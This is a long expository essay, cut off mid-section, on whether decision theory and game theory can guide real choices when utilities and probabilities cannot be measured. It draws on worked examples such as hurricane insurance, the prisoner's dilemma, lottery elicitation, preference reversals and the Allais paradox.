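# Whether decision theory and game theory teach practical lessons when their inputs cannot be measured

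## What the theories need to know, and the objection that nobody knows it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a government, a machine) chooses, or ought to choose, without knowing what each option will lead to. Game theory covers situations where the result also depends on what other agents choose, such as chess, wage bargaining or an arms race. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God the rational choice, and Daniel Bernoulli proposed the central rule of decision theory in 1738. The modern fields date from the mid-twentieth century, above all from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

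Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018), in *Decision Theory Made Relevant*, recall that people at that time expected decision theory to capture and perhaps replace managers' intuition, and to give the right answer in practically every managerial situation. They think it has not done so. Apart from research departments in finance and some capital-intensive industries, practitioners make little explicit use of it. Theorists, meanwhile, have given much of their attention to abstract dilemmas that consist only of options, outcomes, probabilities and players. The most famous is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Another is Newcomb's problem, in which a highly reliable predictor has already acted on a guess about what the agent will choose. Critics doubt that anyone can apply lessons from such cases to serious choices, where nobody can determine the numbers. Whether they are right depends on which numbers the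 theories require and what the numbers are used for.

### A decision table

Gilboa and colleagues explain the parts of a decision using the example of a householder considering hurricane insurance. Her acts, or options, are to insure or not to insure. The states of the world are the ways that things outside her control may turn out, here a hurricane or no hurricane. Each combination of an act and a state yields one outcome, and the description of an outcome has to include everything about the result that matters to her.

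| | Hurricane | No hurricane |
|---|---|---|
| Insure | Loses house, receives compensation: 90 | No damage, pays premium: 99.5 |
| Do not insure | Loses house, receives nothing: 0 | No damage, pays nothing: 100 |

The outcomes are theirs, but the numbers are illustrative utilities, which represent how strongly the householder prefers each outcome and need not match the sums of money involved. The start and end of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, but the relative sizes of the gaps matter. Paying a premium in a calm year lowers her utility by half a point, while going without compensation in a hurricane lowers it by 90. Numbers whose gaps are meaningful in this way give cardinal information. Ranking the four outcomes from best to worst would give only ordinal information, which is not enough here.

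She also needs a subjective probability for each state, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how confident she is that the state will come about. Gilboa and colleagues take 0.01 for the hurricane, which leaves 0.99 for no hurricane. The expected utility of an act is then the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by the probability of the state that produces it:

EU(act) = p(state 1) × u(outcome 1) + p(state 2) × u(outcome 2) + …

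For the householder this gives:

- Insure: 0.01 × 90 + 0.99 × 99.5 = 99.405
- Do not insure: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99

The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so she should insure. Equivalently, Gilboa and colleagues say that insurance is worth buying if the utility she loses by paying the premium in a calm year is less than 0.01/0.99, or about 1 per cent, of the utility she loses by having no compensation after a hurricane. One per cent of 90 is 0.9, and she loses only 0.5 by paying the premium. But suppose she minds the premium slightly more and rates a calm year with insurance at 99 instead of 99.5. The expected utility of insuring falls to 98.91, and she should go without. A change of half a point on a hundred-point scale reverses the answer, and she can't work out by calculation which rating is correct.

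The layout of the table is also an input. It works only if the householder cannot influence which state occurs. She cannot influence whether a hurricane comes, but she can take precautions against fire, so "fire" and "no fire" cannot serve as states. Gilboa and colleagues instead define each state by what would happen under each of her choices, such as "no fire whatever she does" or "a fire only if she takes no precautions".

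It is harder to decide how much detail to include. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, considers whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. With two states (the boat is seaworthy or it is not), even odds and some assumed utilities, living on the boat has an expected utility of 110 and staying at home has 100. She then calls this table "hopelessly underspecified". She also cares whether her money will last, and exactly how much of it she will have, so each state should be split into many. Savage called a table with every eventuality that might matter to the agent a "grand world" problem, and real people only ever solve "small world" versions of it. Thoma reports the philosopher James Joyce's condition that it is rational to rely on the small table to the extent that one has good reason to believe the grand one would give the same answer. The condition is sensible, but to meet it she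 needs to know something about the grand table, which she cannot write out.

### A game

In a game, unlike in a householder's decision about hurricanes, the other side also reasons and forms expectations. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen's *Philosophy of Game Theory* defines a game by its players, the strategies open to each, the information each has, and the payoffs. A strategy is a complete plan for every point at which the player may have to move, and the payoffs are the utility each player receives from each combination of strategies. By convention, the payoffs include every consideration that could influence a player's choice, apart from her beliefs. If she cares about the other player or hates breaking a promise, the numbers have to reflect it.

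According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get the credit for the best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma. They worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation where mathematicians studied military strategy, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of a prosecutor who holds two suspects in separate cells and offers to free either one who confesses while the other stays silent. They both go to prison with early parole if both confess, and get token sentences if both stay silent. Staying silent is called "cooperating" and confessing is called "defecting". A common choice of payoffs, also used in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, is 5, 3, 1 and 0. Row's payoff comes first in each cell of the payoff table.

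| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for Row whatever Column does, which means that it dominates cooperating. Column is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

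Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player who alone switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, to use the argument from dominance each player needs to know only how their own payoffs rank.

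Many games require more information. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen begin with the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a deer only together but either can catch a hare alone. Say that a share of the deer is worth 2 to each hunter, a hare 1, and an empty bag 0. Neither option dominates. If both hunt the deer, neither gains by switching alone, and the same holds if both hunt hares, so there are two equilibria. Even a hunter who knows both sets of payoffs exactly can't tell from them which to choose. She also needs a probability that the other will hunt the deer, and should hunt it herself only if that probability is above one half. The other hunter has to make the same estimate about her.

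### The objection

The householder's problem took two lines of arithmetic once the numbers were given. Before that, someone had to see that insurance was an option, list the possible outcomes, and judge how bad and how likely each one was. In most serious choices, those steps are nearly all of the work, and the theory applies only after they are done.

Some theorists have said much the same about their own subject. *Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024) opens with the remark that reasoning can begin only after someone has supplied premises, both values to achieve and facts about the world. John Harsanyi, a game theorist whom Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen quote, wrote in 1966 that game theory is purely formal and gains empirical content only through assumptions about what particular people prefer and about other matters of fact. Ken Binmore, another game theorist, separates modelling a situation (constructing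 the game) from analysing it (solving the game). Every motive has to enter at the modelling stage. This separation protects the analysis from much criticism. If two friends cooperate in what looked like a Prisoner's Dilemma, the analyst can reply that their payoffs were never 5, 3, 1 and 0. But then getting the situation right depends entirely on the modelling, and a theorem about equilibria does not help the modeller find out what the two friends want.

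Gilboa and colleagues describe the practical difficulties of supplying the theory's inputs. Insurers can estimate the probability of a hurricane or a fire from records, but for a financial crisis, a war or a cure for a type of cancer there are too few similar and causally independent past cases to count. The standard advice is to use subjective probabilities, but it includes no method for finding them. Many people feel that their beliefs are too vague to express as a number, and several people who must decide together may never agree on one. Utilities can also be hard to find. When outcomes are sums of money, a theorist can work out someone's utilities from her answers to simple questions about risk. But a person choosing a career has to weigh income against satisfaction and working conditions against prestige, and may have no single scale for comparing them. In business strategy, the list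 of states is often too long and unwieldy to write down. The list of possible acts may be endless, and a large part of the job is thinking of a good one.

Overlooking a possible state or act is a more serious problem than not knowing a probability or utility. When a probability or utility is unknown, one can see that it is missing from the table and at least try a range of values for it. But nobody can check how far the answer depends on a state or an act that nobody has thought of.

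Another complaint is that the theories require too much computation. Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, credited expected utility and game theory with "enormous conceptual clarification" but denied that they had produced, for most cases, advice that people and computers of limited power could use. Computers have improved a great deal since, so this complaint has lost some of its force. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a manager who must assign 12 salespeople to 12 territories at the lowest travel and relocation cost. Standard software can quickly find the best of about 479 million possible assignments because the manager can write down all 144 costs. Simon also discussed inputs. He said that practical tools must run on the kinds of data available in the real world, and that a model decision-maker with full probability distributions is of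 little use to someone who has none.

The most sweeping version of the objection comes from Ariel Rubinstein, a distinguished game theorist. He told Roell in *The best books on Game Theory* that he had never seen a game theorist give advice, based on the theory, that was more useful than a layman's. He accepts that some game theorists give good advice, but he attributes this to their being clever and practical. He compares game theory with logic, which is interesting but which a good judge does not need to know. Rubinstein is well placed to know, but he offers no count of cases and calls his own views extreme compared with his colleagues'. He also claims that game theory "categorically" cannot help, which his experience alone could not establish. He regards models as fables, and argues that abstraction discards most of the details, which are very relevant in real life.

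Rubinstein has since written a fable about the missing input, *A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist* (2026). An employer who has read some game theory has 17 pretexts for docking his governess's wage, each by one rouble. After each demand she can accept, or leave with the wage as it then stands. He assumes that leaving would cost her 8.5 roubles, and reasons backwards from the last demand. With nine demands left she would refuse the next one, because accepting all nine would cost her more than leaving. He would therefore stop after eight, and he concludes that she will accept those eight because they cost her less than leaving. He makes the first demand, and she refuses it and picks up a suitcase she had already packed. His reasoning was valid, but the 8.5 was a guess, and if leaving cost her less than one rouble, she was right to go at once. A defender of the theory will say that the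 employer needed a better number, and the critic will agree but ask how he could have got one.

### What a practical lesson could be

Rubinstein objects to advice about what to do tomorrow, but people who call decision theory or game theory useful often mean something else. Thoma distinguishes using the theory to guide one's own choice from using it to judge whether someone acted rationally, to predict behaviour, or to make sense of it. She notes that a theory could be good for judging choices but bad for guiding them if most people are poor at working out their expected utilities and do better with simpler rules. At least six different things can be called practical lessons, and they do not all require the same inputs.

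The most demanding kind of lesson is a verdict in a particular case, such as that this householder should insure this year. It requires the whole decision table, or enough of it to settle which act is best, and the objection is strongest here. A general principle such as "Never choose an option that is worse in every state" contains nobody's utilities, but we still need some reason to believe that it holds outside the invented cases that make it look attractive.

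An explanation requires the situation to resemble the model. Someone who says that two countries keep arming because they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma has to show that each country ranks the outcomes in roughly the order the game requires, but not how large the payoffs are. A forecast that both will keep arming is a stronger claim, but it is easier to check than the other kinds of claim because anyone can wait and see whether it comes true, however doubtful the payoffs behind it.

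Theorists can also specify how an agent or an institution should work. The designer may then not need to measure the inputs, since she may write a machine's utilities herself, or set auction rules under which bidders act on their own valuations, which they know better than she does. Lastly, the theory may improve a discussion. Two directors who disagree about buying a company may discover, when they try to fill in a table, that they want the same things and differ only about how likely the purchase is to succeed. They can discover this even if they leave half the table blank. Gilboa and colleagues base much of their defence on this use of the theory as a framework for dialogue.

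The objection may therefore hold for only some of these lessons. If nobody can say how much the householder minds paying a premium, nobody can show that she ought to pay it, but she would still be wrong to pick a policy that costs more than another and covers less.

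## How utilities and probabilities are measured, and where measurement fails

Defenders of decision theory usually reply that an analyst can infer the missing numbers from the agent's choices. In this process, called elicitation, the agent only has to say which of two options she prefers, and the analyst works out her utilities and probabilities from a series of such answers. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, described a way to do this in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later built their theory of utility on the same idea.

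### Utilities from lotteries, probabilities from bets

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the procedure using three holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Her ranking leaves open whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, the analyst takes four steps:

1. Give the worst outcome, Amsterdam, a utility of 0 and the best, Cardiff, a utility of 1.
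2. Offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery ticket that wins Cardiff with probability p and otherwise sends her to Amsterdam.
3. Raise or lower p until she finds the ticket and Bangkok equally good.
4. Take that value of p as the utility of Bangkok.

Suppose she finds Bangkok and the ticket equally good when p is 3/4. The ticket's expected utility is then 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4. If she had instead found Bangkok equal to a ticket with only a small chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would have been close to Amsterdam's.

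The traveller can use the result to evaluate options that nobody has asked her about. Suppose a travel agent offers a mystery package with a 30 per cent chance of Cardiff, 50 per cent of Bangkok and 20 per cent of Amsterdam. Its expected utility is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.675. Bangkok for certain has a utility of 0.75, so she should choose it over the package.

The same procedure is much less useful to the householder deciding whether to insure against a hurricane. Her best outcome (100) was a calm year without paying a premium, and her worst (0) was losing the house without compensation. To find the utility of paying the premium in a calm year, the analyst asks what risk of the worst outcome she would accept to avoid paying. If she says 1 in 200, the utility is 99.5 and she should insure. If she says 1 in 100, the utility is 99 and she should not. The advice therefore depends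 on her being able to distinguish between two very small risks. This question is also nearly the same as her original one. When the chance of a hurricane is 1 in 100, going without insurance is a lottery with a 99 per cent chance of her best outcome and a 1 per cent chance of her worst. She turned to the theory because she could not decide whether to accept that lottery, but the analyst needs her to judge how good it is before the theory can advise her.

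Once an analyst has someone's utilities, he can use bets to find her probabilities. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, sets out Ramsey's method. Take a best outcome b, a worst outcome w and one in between, m, such that the agent finds m for certain exactly as good as a bet that yields b if an event E happens and w if it doesn't. If she maximises expected utility, then

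p(E) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)).

Suppose the traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as a ticket that sends her to Cardiff if it rains tomorrow and to Amsterdam if it stays dry. Her probability of rain is (0.75 − 0)/(1 − 0), or 0.75.

The holiday lotteries used chances that the traveller already knew, but Ramsey's method does not need known chances. Buchak explains in *Decision Theory* that Ramsey looked for someone who wants a prize, does not otherwise care how a coin lands, and is indifferent between winning the prize on heads and winning it on tails. She must think heads and tails equally likely. If she finds an outcome as good as a gamble on that coin between two others, the utility of that outcome is halfway between theirs. The analyst can repeat this step to build the whole utility scale.

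The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti measured probabilities by how much people would pay for bets. If Ann will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, her probability of rain is 0.3, provided that each extra cent matters equally to her. Savage used only comparisons between bets. If Ann would rather have a prize depend on rain than on a particular horse winning, she thinks rain is more likely. An analyst can turn these comparisons into numbers by offering her the same prize on a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. If she prefers to bet on rain when 29 tickets win and on the draw when 31 do, her probability of rain is about 0.3.

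### What a representation theorem proves

These procedures work only if the agent's choices form a regular pattern. A representation theorem is a proof of which patterns are regular enough. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states for preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
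- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third prize into both.

Continuity guarantees that the traveller has an answer at step 3. Some people reject it because they say they would not accept any chance of death for ten dollars, but they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, which carries a small chance of death.

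The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Savage's theorem goes further because his axioms don't assume that any chances are given in advance. If an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, those preferences determine both her utilities and a single set of probabilities for events.

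The probabilities and utilities that a representation theorem derives from a person's preferences need not describe what is going on in her mind. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but acts to keep her safe. The theorem still yields his old probabilities and utilities, although they no longer describe him. Such a case may be impossible in practice, but Meacham and Weisberg argue that ruling it out requires a further claim about human psychology, which the theorem does not supply.

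The utilities also cannot be compared between people. Two travellers may both place Bangkok's utility three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, even if the first would love to visit Cardiff and the second merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. For the same reason, two players who each get a payoff of 3 in a Prisoner's Dilemma may not be equally pleased.

### Whether the numbers can guide anyone

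The utilities summarize preferences the agent already has. The philosopher Michael Resnik, whom Neth quotes, concluded that people with enough preferences for the theorem to apply do not need the theory, because "they will already prefer what it would advise them to prefer". The householder's difficulty is an example, because anyone who can answer the analyst's questions about her can nearly answer her original question.

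The traveller is better placed, because she had an opinion about Bangkok and the lottery ticket but none about the mystery package, and she could use the first to calculate the second. Resnik's argument holds in full only for an agent who has already compared every pair of options, which nobody has done. But if the traveller looks at the package again and finds that she prefers it to Bangkok, her preferences break the axioms. She could give up the new preference, or decide that she was wrong to call the ticket and Bangkok equal at 3/4. Whether anything can settle which judgment was mistaken depends on what a utility is.

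On a mentalistic reading, utilities and probabilities are real features of a person's psychology, such as the strength of her desires and her degree of confidence. Her choices are evidence about them, as a thermometer reading is evidence about temperature. On a behaviouristic reading, the numbers only represent her preferences and do not describe anything further. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that philosophers typically hold the mentalistic view and economists the behaviouristic one. Gilboa (2011), in *Problems in Decision Theory*, says that most economists would answer "not much" if asked what the utility function means.

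The choice of reading affects what an adviser can say. Buchak separates two meanings of "maximise expected utility". It can mean that you should choose the option with the highest expectation, given the utilities you have, or only that your preferences should fit some set of utilities. On the mentalistic reading, an adviser can tell the traveller that she wants Bangkok more than she realises and is making a mistake about the package. On the behaviouristic reading, he can tell her only that her preferences do not fit together and that she should change at least one of them.

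Okasha concludes that the mentalistic reading better describes how people decide, but that theorists need the behaviouristic one to say how people ought to decide. Neth attributes to him and to the philosopher James Dreier the view that the theory's only advice is to obey the axioms, which makes it a theory of consistency. Following that advice can still save someone money. Suppose a woman prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. If she starts with A, she will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to swap C for A. She then has A again but less money, and she could repeat the same trades.

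Neth admits that he has no decisive objection to this view, but he dislikes it because it would make decision theory largely irrelevant to people, who are almost certain to break some axiom. That seems too harsh, since advice about consistency is meant for people who break axioms. The view's real weakness is that it does not settle which of their preferences they should give up. Neth's remedy is a theorem with weaker axioms, which relies mainly on bets that offer the same two prizes on different events. It lets an analyst recover the probabilities of someone who does not maximise expected utility. This is an improvement, but the analyst would still need that person's utilities to give them advice.

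The mentalistic reading has problems too. In *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, Thoma argues that it brings in controversial claims about the mental causes of choice that don't fit even many choices people make deliberately and for good reasons. José Luis Bermúdez argues that no single reading lets decision theory do all three of guiding, assessing and explaining choices, and that the theory therefore cannot do any of them properly. Buchak (2009), in a review with the same title as his book, *Decision Theory and Rationality*, finds the first claim mostly convincing but doubts the second. She thinks a theory may be good for judging a choice even if the person choosing could not have used it.

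### Answers that depend on the question

Both readings assume that the agent's answers show stable preferences, but experiments give reason to doubt this. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatens 600 lives. In the version Buchak describes, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. People tend to prefer the certain programme. When the experimenters describe the same programmes by the number of deaths (400 for certain, or a 1/3 chance of none and a 2/3 chance of 600), people tend to prefer the gamble.

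This is the holiday procedure with p set at 1/3. If saving everyone has a utility of 1 and saving nobody has 0, preferring the certain programme implies a utility above 1/3 for saving 200 people, and preferring the gamble implies one below 1/3. Changing the wording moves the measured utility from one side of 1/3 to the other. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) treat it as a basic requirement of rational choice that a change in wording should not reverse a preference.

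Answers also vary with the procedure, even when the wording stays the same. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) ran three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. The students repeatedly chose between two bets, one with a higher chance of winning and the other with a larger prize, and later priced each bet separately. Students who had chosen the bet with the higher chance of winning often put a higher price on the other one. Their interview with one student includes the numbers for such a pair.

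| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Times chosen | Prices he gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger prize | 11/36 to win 1,600 points | 25/36 to lose 150 points | 0 of 3 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Likelier win | 35/36 to win 400 points | 1/36 to lose 100 points | 3 of 3 | 400, 400, 400 |

On average the two bets pay almost the same, about 385 points for the bet with the larger prize and 386 for the bet with the better chance of winning. By choosing the bet with the better chance, the student implied that it had the higher expected utility. But if his price for a bet is the number of points he finds as good as the bet, the one with the larger prize was worth at least 500 points to him and the other only 400. If he prefers more points to fewer, no set of utilities fits both his choice and his prices. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his prices and choices, he said yes.

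Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, while people who choose between two bets have no such starting point. The prize therefore weighs more heavily in prices than in choices. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among gamblers in a casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. According to Collins and James (2015), the preference reversals survived Grether and Plott's changes to the method.

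In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996), Cox and Grether had people value bets in markets with several participants, and Collins and James report that preference reversals became less common. Prices from a market with repeated rounds may therefore be better measurements than the answers people give alone. But someone choosing a career or deciding whether to go to war can't practise the same decision several times.

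The French economist Maurice Allais found a conflict in people's choices that does not seem to be a mistake. Neth's version has four lotteries. People choose first between a sure million and a mixed bet, and then between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million.

| | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | – | 100% | – |
| Mixed bet | 1% | 89% | 10% |
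| 11 per cent shot | 89% | 11% | – |
| 10 per cent shot | 90% | – | 10% |

Many people prefer a sure million to a bet with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, because they do not want to risk ending up with nothing when they could be rich for certain. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million, since they will probably win nothing either way and the larger prize is worth one more point of risk. Suppose nothing has a utility of 0, one million a utility of u and five million a utility of 1. Under expected utility theory, the first choice implies that u > 0.89u + 0.1, so u is more than 10/11. The second implies that 0.1 > 0.11u, so u is less than 10/11. An analyst who measured u from only one of these choices would get a plausible answer, but it would be incompatible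 with the answer from the other.

The Allais choices violate independence, since the options in each pair differ only in what happens in 11 cases out of 100. Theorists disagree about whether that is irrational. Gilboa proposes asking the people who make the choices. He calls a way of choosing irrational for someone if she would want to change it after seeing it analyzed, without learning any new facts. If she wants to change her Allais choices once she understands independence, her revised choices are more useful to the analyst. If she understands the axiom and keeps her choices, the analyst cannot use the theory to measure her utilities, and on Gilboa's view it also fails as a standard of rationality for her.

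Other departures are more obviously mistakes. Neth reports an experiment by Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete in which most people preferred a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $12, 5 per cent of $90 and 85 per cent of $96 to one with a 5 per cent chance of $12, 5 per cent of $14 and 90 per cent of $96. The lottery they rejected has at least as good a chance of paying any given amount or more, and a better chance of paying at least $14 and of paying $96. Few people would defend their choice after seeing this, so an analyst has good reason to discard it.

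### Preferences and probabilities that may not be there

At step 3 of the holiday procedure, the analyst adjusted p until the traveller was indifferent. Someone choosing between life as a doctor and life as a rock star, an example Neth uses, may never be indifferent in this sense. She may think neither career is better without thinking they are exactly equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for doctors should make her prefer medicine, but for many people it would not. When the analyst offers her lotteries against the career in medicine, she may clearly reject those with p below 0.4, clearly accept those with p above 0.8, and have no preference in between. He can make her choose anyway, and if "preference" just means what she chooses, her preferences are then complete. But her choices in that range would be arbitrary, and he would still record a utility based on them.

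According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists hold that rationality does not require complete preferences, and most follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that a person could complete her preferences without breaking the other axioms. This standard is reasonable, but it allows many completions, and two of them may rank different careers first.

People can also state a probability without enough evidence to support it. Gilboa asks whether the American president six years from now will be a Democrat. An economist in the dominant tradition must give a single probability, such as 37 or 62 per cent, and cannot answer "between 40 and 60 per cent" or "I don't know". Ann can always name a price for a bet on the election, but when she has too little evidence for a probability, Gilboa and others think it may be more rational to admit this than to act as if she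 had enough. Theories that use a range of probabilities start from the premise that the evidence may not support a single one.

Savage's theorem requires still more preferences, because it applies only to an agent who can compare every possible assignment of outcomes to states. The householder's table has four outcomes and two states, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 assignments, but only two are options she has. In one of the other fourteen, she loses her house to a hurricane in a year with no hurricane. Ten outcomes and ten states would give ten billion assignments. This is another reason to work with what Savage called small worlds, but small worlds make the measurements less reliable. "Loses house, receives compensation" covers both years in which the insurer pays at once and years in which it pays after a lawsuit. The householder's 90 is therefore an average over possibilities she has not listed,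 and it may change when she lists them.

In practice, people spend much of their effort drawing up the decision table. Hansson, in *Decision Theory* (1994), cites research by Henry Mintzberg and colleagues on 25 decision processes in organisations. In 21 of them, finding and designing options took more work than either identifying the problem or choosing.

Even when someone has definite utilities and probabilities, she may not know what they are. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, argue that this is normal for everyone. They call a state of mind luminous if anyone in it can know that she is in it, and they deny that utilities and probabilities are luminous. Nobody can feel the difference between a confidence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. Differences that small rarely matter, but the householder's decision depended on half a percentage point, and people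 can be wrong about their own beliefs by much more than that.

Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a case in which Jane's probability of rain is 1/2, but she is only 50% confident that it is. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her probability of rain is anything other than 1/2 and costs her $1 if it is 1/2. Calculated from her own probabilities, the bet's expected value is 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $1, or 50 cents, so under the standard rule she should accept. Yet she is bound to lose, because her probability of rain is 1/2. Isaacs and Levinstein propose calculating expected utility as if the agent were certain of her actual utilities, probabilities and options. Under this rule Jane should refuse, which is the right choice, but she can't reliably follow the rule because she doesn't know the fact that makes the bet a bad one. They accept this drawback and reply that standard theories are sometimes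 hard to follow too.

### The other players' numbers

A player in a game needs all this information about other people as well as about herself. To judge how likely the other hunter is to go for the deer, a player in the stag hunt has to consider how much he values the deer and the hare, and how likely he thinks she is to go for the deer herself. His estimate depends on what he believes about her payoffs and about her estimate of what he will do. In *Concerns Regarding Game Theory*, LaValle calls the need to know other players' costs one of the theory's most basic limitations. He says that attempts to model uncertainty about those costs lead to "infinite reflection", in which each player has beliefs about the other's beliefs without end.

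Harsanyi found a way to write such a game down. According to Gilboa, Harsanyi's idea was to include every source of uncertainty in the model, so that players have probabilities about the world, about one another's beliefs, and so on. The players derive all these probabilities by updating a "prior", a set of probabilities they supposedly held before they knew anything, even who they were. Gilboa thinks solving such games can be insightful. But the method makes the measurement problem larger, because the modeller must supply every player's beliefs at every level, and no actual person ever held the prior.

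Elicitation is also harder with an opponent. The traveller had no reason to mislead the analyst about Bangkok, but a firm in a wage dispute can gain by exaggerating how easily it could survive a strike, and its earlier behaviour may have been a bluff. Auction designers can sometimes set rules that give bidders a reason to reveal how much they value an item, but a union negotiator can't impose such rules on the firm.

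### Four meanings of "cannot be measured"

People who object that nobody can measure the inputs of a serious choice may be describing any of four situations, which call for different responses.

Sometimes a quantity is unknown only because nobody has measured it yet, and the remedy is to ask. The analyst learned the traveller's utility for Bangkok by putting a few questions to her. A committee that complains of not knowing its members' priorities, but has never asked them to choose between two budgets, could do the same.

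A quantity may also be measurable, but only with more time, money or effort. A company that does not know how many people would buy a new product can sell it in a few towns first, and a mountaineer can collect more weather records before she attempts a summit. Whether to do so is itself a decision, which depends on how much time, money or effort the information would take and on whether any result would change their plans. They may run out of time first, but that does not show that the quantity cannot be measured.

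Other quantities have no accepted measurement procedure. Lichtenstein and Slovic's student priced one bet higher but clearly preferred the other when choosing between them, so pricing and choice gave opposite rankings. Asking more questions would not help without a reason to trust one method over the other. Markets and reflection may supply a reason in some cases. In other cases, an analyst who reports a single utility has also chosen a method, and another analyst could honestly report a different number.

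Finally, there may be nothing to measure. If a woman has not formed a preference between medicine and music, then on the behaviouristic reading she does not yet have utilities for them. On the mentalistic reading she might have a strength of desire that she has not noticed, but she might also have none. If her answers are unstable, it is often hard for an observer to tell whether the method is poor or she has no stable desire to report. If she has none, a better questionnaire will not help her, and an analyst who enters a number in her table is deciding it for her.

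## Conclusions that need only a ranking or a threshold

An analyst who cannot find someone's exact utilities may still know how that person ranks the outcomes, or that a probability lies between 60 and 90 per cent. Sometimes that is enough, because in some problems the inputs can change a great deal without changing the answer. The hurricane insurance problem was hard because a change of half a point on a hundred-point scale reversed the answer.

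Dominance arguments need the least information. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a player needs only the ranking of her own payoffs to see that she should defect. If her payoffs were 1,000, 3, 2 and −50 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she should still defect.

But a ranking can also be hard to determine. Alexander Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, notes that some people cooperate in laboratory versions of the game even when they play only once. Experimenters control the sums of money but not how players rank the outcomes, and the dominance argument does not apply to a player who prefers $3 and a clear conscience to $5.

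### A threshold in the repeated game

Many people who face a Prisoner's Dilemma will meet the same partner again. Suppose two players play round after round, and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction d of the same payoff now. The fraction d is lower if a player is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. A perfectly patient player who always sees an 80 per cent chance of another round has a d of 0.8.

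Suppose also that both follow the strategy of cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for ever. To see whether either could gain by breaking the pattern, compare two totals:

- If she keeps cooperating, she gets 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which equals 3/(1 − d).
- If she defects now, she gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − d) shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, which means d is at least 0.5. In terms of the payoffs, this threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1). The numerator is what she gains at once by defecting, and the denominator is that gain plus the 2 points she then loses in each later round.

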